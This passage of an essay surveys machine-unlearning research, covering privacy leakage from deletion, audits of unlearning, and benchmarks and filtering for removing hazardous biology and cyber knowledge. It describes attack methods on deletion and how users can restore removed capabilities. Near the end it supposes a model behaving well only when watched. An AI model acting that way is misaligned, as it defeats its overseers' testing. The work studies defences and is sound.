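Hayes and colleagues also attacked the retained images. More than half of these were easier to recognise as training data after unlearning with either of the two best methods than before. The share was nearly 70% with a third method, which raised the error on the forget set while training on the retain set. This is probably because many unlearning methods repair the model by training it further on the retain set, which makes it fit those images more closely. Nearly all the leading contest entries also trained further on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues did not test those entries, but the contest's score would not have detected the problem, because it measured privacy only on the forget set.

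Later work has found in more settings that unlearning can make retained data easier to identify. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) showed this with an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and never seen, tested on five unlearning methods and six datasets. All three defences in the study involved a trade-off with accuracy, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave the best balance. The attacker may even be the person who requests the deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) showed that someone who can query the model before and after her request learns considerably more about the retained data.

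*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that deleting some people's data can expose the data that remains, even with full retraining. Suppose a website publishes the exact median salary of its members and recalculates it after every deletion. Someone who controls several fake accounts with very high salaries can delete them two at a time. Each time, the median moves down one place and reveals another member's salary, even though the site has handled every deletion perfectly. The paper also constructs tasks in which an attacker can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost the entire dataset, although the same tasks are safe if nobody deletes anything. The number of records the attacker needs to control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

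This result covers certain tasks and does not show that anyone could do the same to a face classifier, but it undermines the assumption that perfect retraining is automatically safe for everyone. Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that limits what a deletion may reveal about the remaining people while still permitting sums and statistical learning.

### What removal leaves behind

Even if removal worked and harmed nobody else, it might not give the person what she wanted. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between the aims of unlearning and its methods:

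1. Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs, which also depend on what the user puts in.
4. Control over outputs is not control over what people do with them.
5. Unlearning can change things that nobody meant to change.

The extra leakage from retained images is an example of the last. The second and third matter most for deletion requests, and three of the paper's privacy examples show how much they matter.

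In the first example, a company removes every record of a woman's phone number and retrains its model. The model may still be able to generate the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This poses little privacy risk. A random guess would rarely match her number among the ten million possible seven-digit numbers, and the user would have no reason to connect it with her. If the model regularly gives the right number next to her name, it has most likely learned it from a copy the company missed.

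Sources that a deletion request misses are a serious problem. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes a request to delete a record from a request to make its content unrecoverable. In one experiment, the researchers planted a secret that a trigger phrase would elicit, then unlearned the document that contained it. The model passed a verifier that checked whether it still produced the content, yet the trigger phrase elicited the secret every time. The documents linking the phrase to the secret looked like ordinary text and were in the retain set, so an unlearning method that worked as intended would preserve what the model had learned from them.

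The second example is harder to answer. A user gives the model someone's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people. Deleting the person's records can't prevent this, because the inference doesn't depend on them. A statistician with a good survey could make the same inference, so the harm comes more from the inference itself than from any remaining trace of the person's data. California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of a consumer. A company can delete a stored inference like any other record. If the model is merely able to make the inference, Bogen and colleagues think suppression may be more suitable.

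The third example is a family photograph. If one person in it requests deletion, the company has to decide whether the picture belongs in the forget set, and whether to include others where she appears only in the background. The contest avoided this difficulty by giving every person a separate set of images. Retraining does not solve the problem either, because the result depends on the company's list of pictures to leave out. Compiling that list would require searching a huge dataset for her face with tools that make mistakes. The search is also awkward because it uses her pictures when she wants the company to stop using them.

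### When removal is enough

Bogen and colleagues give the best reply to their own objections. If the wrong was that a company used someone's data without her consent, removing the data may put it right. The model might still produce something that resembles her or infer something about her, but only from data that other people had agreed to share. On this view, the phone number and the health condition are not objections to removal, because removal was never meant to prevent such outputs. The data must actually be removed, however, so a filter would not be enough.

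When people object to their data being exposed more than to its use without consent, courts may accept a developer's reasonable efforts to prevent exposure. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's duty to remove links from searches for a person's name. Google had to remove the links from its search engine's versions for EU countries and take measures to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them. It did not have to remove the links worldwide or delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues think this closely resembles output suppression, and expect a court to ask how hard it is to extract the suppressed data.

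The comparison is limited because the court was mainly deciding how far EU law reaches geographically, and because a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while an AI developer has copied the data and trained on it. The ruling is therefore little evidence that a filter satisfies Article 17, though it does show that European judges can accept a remedy with known gaps.

Differential privacy limits the effect of each training example before anyone asks for deletion, but the limit weakens as requests accumulate. This counts against the argument, made by some people, that differential privacy makes unlearning unnecessary. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, leaving out one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. For 100 examples, the factor is at most e^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The same factor applies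 to one person with 100 photographs in the training data, unless the developer sets the limit per person.

Shrishak therefore suggests combining differential privacy with a retirement policy. The company deletes each person's data from its records on request, and after enough requests it scraps the model and trains a new one. This seems a sensible compromise for models that are cheap enough to replace. But it doesn't help with models already trained without differential privacy, and a person who objects to any use of her pictures may not care that they had little influence on the model.

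### Who could check a deletion

People who ask a company to unlearn their data usually have to trust that it did. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable. A company could even claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model, because training on different data can sometimes produce the same parameters.

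An outside auditor could query the model, but this creates a new privacy risk. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a company that carries out only a fraction η of the required change to its model. With η = 1 it is honest, and with η = 0 it does nothing. The auditor follows the rules but is curious about the people whose data remain. For a query x, let audit(x) be the difference between the answers of the honestly and the partly unlearned model. Let leak(x) be the difference that one retained person's presence in the training data makes to the answer. For convex models, Tang and colleagues prove that

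|leak(x)| ≥ κ · |audit(x)| − (√(1 − ρ²) / n) · ‖g‖ · ‖h‖.

Here n is the number of training examples, g is the retained person's influence on the parameters, and h is the sensitivity of the answer to changes in the parameters. ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how closely that person's influence aligns with G, the combined influence of the forget set. If they align perfectly, the last term vanishes, and any query that exposes a cheating company also reveals something about that person. If they are unrelated, the inequality does not guarantee a leak. The people most at risk are therefore those whose data resemble what the company was supposed to delete.

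The definitions also imply that κ = |ρ| · ‖g‖ / ((1 − η) · ‖G‖). Suppose the company does nothing, and the retained and forgotten examples all pull equally hard in the same direction. If the request covers one example, κ is 1 and the leak is at least as large as the signal the auditor is looking for. If it covers 100, κ is 0.01. So the conflict is sharpest for a small individual request, and an auditor who checks large batches might catch a company that cheats while learning little about any one person. The proof does not cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments on non-convex models.

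The company could instead produce the evidence itself. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how far the probability a language model assigns to a text falls after unlearning. If the drop is clearly larger for the forget set than for the retain set, they count the deletion as auditable. They scored eleven methods on auditability, forgetting, retained ability and leakage, and none met all four requirements.

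Their remedy is to train the model until the gap is wide, and then to hide the gap from users. The original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects the draft if the gap marks it as forgotten material. This improved the average scores, but the model that writes the answers is still the one that trained on the deleted data, so it has forgotten nothing by the contest's definition. A wide gap is also weak evidence once the company has trained the model to produce it.

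*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) recommends first testing any such measure on an exactly retrained model and discarding it if it gives the wrong result. The rule is sound, but both it and Google's 2026 audit require the retraining that companies hope to avoid.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the conflict that Tang and colleagues describe, because the company proves that it ran an agreed procedure and the auditor doesn't need to query the model. Some versions rely on secure hardware. Researchers have forged simpler records of training steps, and even a sound proof shows only that the company followed the procedure. An attack like the one by Hayes and colleagues might still succeed if that procedure was approximate unlearning. If the company retrained the model instead, the proof covers only the photographs it found and listed.

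## Unlearning and the removal of hazardous knowledge

A deletion request concerns particular files, even if some are hard to find, but safety researchers have a vaguer target. They want a language model that can't help someone make a biological weapon, and the ability to give such help may come from thousands of documents, most of them written for good reasons.

### A test of dangerous knowledge

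In March 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a public test of unlearning for safety. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A low score suggests that a model lacks what an attacker would need. A model with a high score may still not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows.

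This work did not derive from the 2023 contest. Li and colleagues cite it only for contrast, as a benchmark for removing specific data samples, whereas they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it. SCRUB, one of the older methods they tested, is linked to the contest through Eleni Triantafillou, one of the method's inventors.

Their own method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Write h(t) for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the word or word fragment t, and h₀(t) for their values in the original model. RMU adjusts the model to minimise

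mean over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by the factor c, which makes the activations hard for later layers to process. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The hazardous texts were biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

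The table gives the percentage of questions that the models answered correctly. Guessing gets 25%.

| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| with selective synaptic dampening | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
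| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

RMU lowered scores on the hazardous questions to near chance and average general-knowledge scores by only one or two points. However, the models did far worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover knowledge that medical students and network administrators need. To check that WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous material, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

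The low scores are a little suspicious. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model that had never studied the subject could still use such clues, yet the models treated with RMU scored about 31%. This suggests that they could no longer process the questions properly, which is different from lacking the knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers. Suppressed knowledge has often been recovered, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, found that none of the families of methods it reviewed is equivalent to retraining without the forget set.

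### Untraining and knowledge removal

The contest's organisers wanted to remove the influence of a complete list of photographs, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole subject using only some of the papers on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., April 2026) argued that researchers had been using one word for both problems, and that this led them to choose the wrong tests.

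Their distinction follows from an older one between training and learning. Training reduces a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces its error on the whole range of cases those examples came from, including ones it has never seen. Each has its own reverse process. As before, let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Let T be the set of all examples in D that show a certain behaviour or concept, with S a representative subset of T.

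- **Untraining** succeeds if U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution, or nearly the same, as A(D∖S).
- **Knowledge removal**, which they call "unlearning", succeeds if U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution, or nearly the same, as A(D∖T).

Untraining is the contest's definition under a new name. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

A high forgetting score in the contest is not evidence that a model has lost a capability. Suppose the training data include 1,000 papers on a dangerous technique, and a developer has found 100 of them and made them the forget set. The original model answers 92% of questions about the technique correctly. A model trained without the 100 papers answers 90% correctly, because the other 900 contain nearly the same information. A model trained without any of the 1,000 answers 30% correctly, a little better than guessing.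 Perfect untraining would produce a model with 90% accuracy, and perfect knowledge removal would produce one with 30%. The model that still knows the technique would get the higher forgetting score, because its outputs on the 100 papers would match those of the retrained models. The safe model would probably get a lower score because it would be too easy to tell apart from them.

In a case like this, even doing nothing could look like success. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a measure of how far a model has memorised an example i:

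mem(i) = P(a model trained on D gets i right) − P(a model trained on D without i gets i right).

A picture of a cat labeled "chair" has a high memorization value, because a model would be unlikely to give that answer unless it had trained on that picture. A paper that repeats what hundreds of others say has a value near zero. If the whole forget set consists of such papers, the correct solution to the untraining problem is to leave the model unchanged, whereas removing the knowledge they contain would require a large change.

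Membership inference can mislead in the same way. An attack might fail to identify any of the 100 papers as training data while the model retains everything it learned from the other 900. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

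Triantafillou and colleagues answer two objections to their new terms. The first is that the field already distinguishes "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that these terms are ambiguous because they could describe either an algorithm's input or its result. Given specific examples, an algorithm may change nothing, remove only the influence of those examples or remove a whole concept, and it is unclear which of these outcomes would count as "data unlearning". The second objection is that no new vocabulary is necessary as long as each paper states its problem clearly. They reply that common terms would help researchers share results and choose suitable methods. This reply is reasonable but weaker than the first, because the field may not settle on common terms. In the same year, for example, Yoon, Jun and No wanted to reserve "machine unlearning" for the task that Triantafillou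 and colleagues call "untraining".

The definition of knowledge removal requires a set T, which limits its use for safety because some capabilities may have no natural T. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from many different pictures. The ability to plan an experiment or find a fault in a program is probably similar. Even where T exists, the sample does not determine it. A hundred papers on one virology technique are also examples of virology in general, so an algorithm that generalises from them could remove too little or too much. Researchers working on large pretrained models usually don't know what the training data were, so their forget set may not be part of D.

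### What a user can put back

Suppose that somebody solved all this and produced a model identical to one that had never seen any of the 1,000 papers. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, which Triantafillou co-wrote, argue that this would still not control what the model can do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The developer wants the model to be unable to perform some task, regardless of where the ability came from.
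2. No unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never having trained on it.
3. Capable language models can learn a new concept or task from a description in their input, which researchers call in-context learning.
4. Forbidden knowledge consists partly of simpler knowledge that permitted tasks also need, so the simpler knowledge has to stay.
5. A user who supplies the missing description can therefore get even a perfectly unlearned model to perform the task.

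They illustrate the fourth premise with animals. A model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes "tiger" but keeps "big" and "striped" for zebras, a user can restore the tiger in one sentence by describing it as a big striped cat. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

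The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how much the user has to supply. A definition of a tiger is short, but the practical knowledge behind a weapon might fill hundreds of pages, and someone who can find and recognise the right ones already has much of what the developer wanted to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models with search tools, which may give attackers little extra help because they could use the search tool directly. But Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe and asks the model to explain the parts she doesn't understand. The model then contributes general understanding, which the developer never meant to remove.

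O'Brien and colleagues tested part of the argument on models trained without text that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, which confirms that the input can supply knowledge a model lacks. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the passage, so the result shows that the models could find answers in a text and is weaker evidence of whether they could reason through a difficult project.

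Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to be perfect, since the harm in a request often depends on its context, and a user may learn from a refusal which information is dangerous. They exclude privacy from their argument. Someone who wants her photographs removed from a model has a claim about its training data, which holds even if a stranger can describe her to the model.

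### Knowledge with two uses

An interim international report on AI safety, prepared for policymakers at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, said that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues respond that developers can remove some material fairly cleanly, because it is harmful in itself or has few legitimate uses. But most relevant knowledge is not harmful in itself and has many legitimate uses. For example, high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without that knowledge.

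They add that harm depends on more than the model. A system that suggests molecules for new drugs can't establish by itself whether they are safe for people, which takes laboratory tests and clinical trials. Similarly, a detail about one chemical reaction may be harmless to almost everyone but complete what a particular user needs to cause harm.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it kept, and that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. They also suggest removing a model's knowledge of how its developers train and test it, a use that has little to do with weapons. A model might use that knowledge to behave well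 only when watched, and removing it could help developers find or prevent such behaviour. The forget set for this would be hard to specify, since a model could work out a good deal about its own situation from general knowledge of AI.

Unlearning can still be useful despite these problems, and its defenders have mostly made more modest claims than the ones critics reject. Li and colleagues call it "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution". A person who has to find the missing knowledge, judge whether it is correct and get it past a filter has more work to do than someone who can simply ask, and some people will give up or make mistakes. This added difficulty would be worthwhile even if a determined expert could overcome it. However, a multiple-choice score can't measure how much extra work unlearning creates.

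To deal with dual use, Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. This protects legitimate research better than removing the knowledge for everyone, but the company has to keep the model on its own servers and verify its customers' identities and intentions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem for models that anyone can download and alter.

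### Leaving the data out

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge by never training on it. In the 2026 definition's terms, filtering the training data is meant to produce A(D∖T) directly. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

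Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which made up about 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. The stricter version removed every flagged document. The milder version did the same in the main training stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model, but a company that wanted to filter the data of an existing model would have to train it again.

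The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biological-threat questions. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking, the best rival safeguard, lowered scores further. It disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

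O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, although they suspect suitable data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests covered one subject. No combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. Filtering and circuit breaking still worked better together than either alone, partly because circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous text in their input.

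Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not reliably for tendencies such as producing toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency does not depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering and the definition of knowledge removal have much the same limit, because both need an identifiable set of sources.

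The weakness that *UnUnlearning* describes could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train one filtered model and let it consult a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Unlike structured access with two models, this would require no version with the hazardous knowledge in its parameters. Other users could still supply such material themselves, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, notes that a filtered model may also find it online.

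Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents. According to *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering gives a better balance between what a model loses and what it keeps, and becomes more effective with scale. Other methods confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to designated parameters, which the developer can later delete. These methods, like the split systems used for exact unlearning, work only if the developer prepares for removal before training.

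Most leading AI companies already use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they filtered out, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked that it had worked. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the filtering works.
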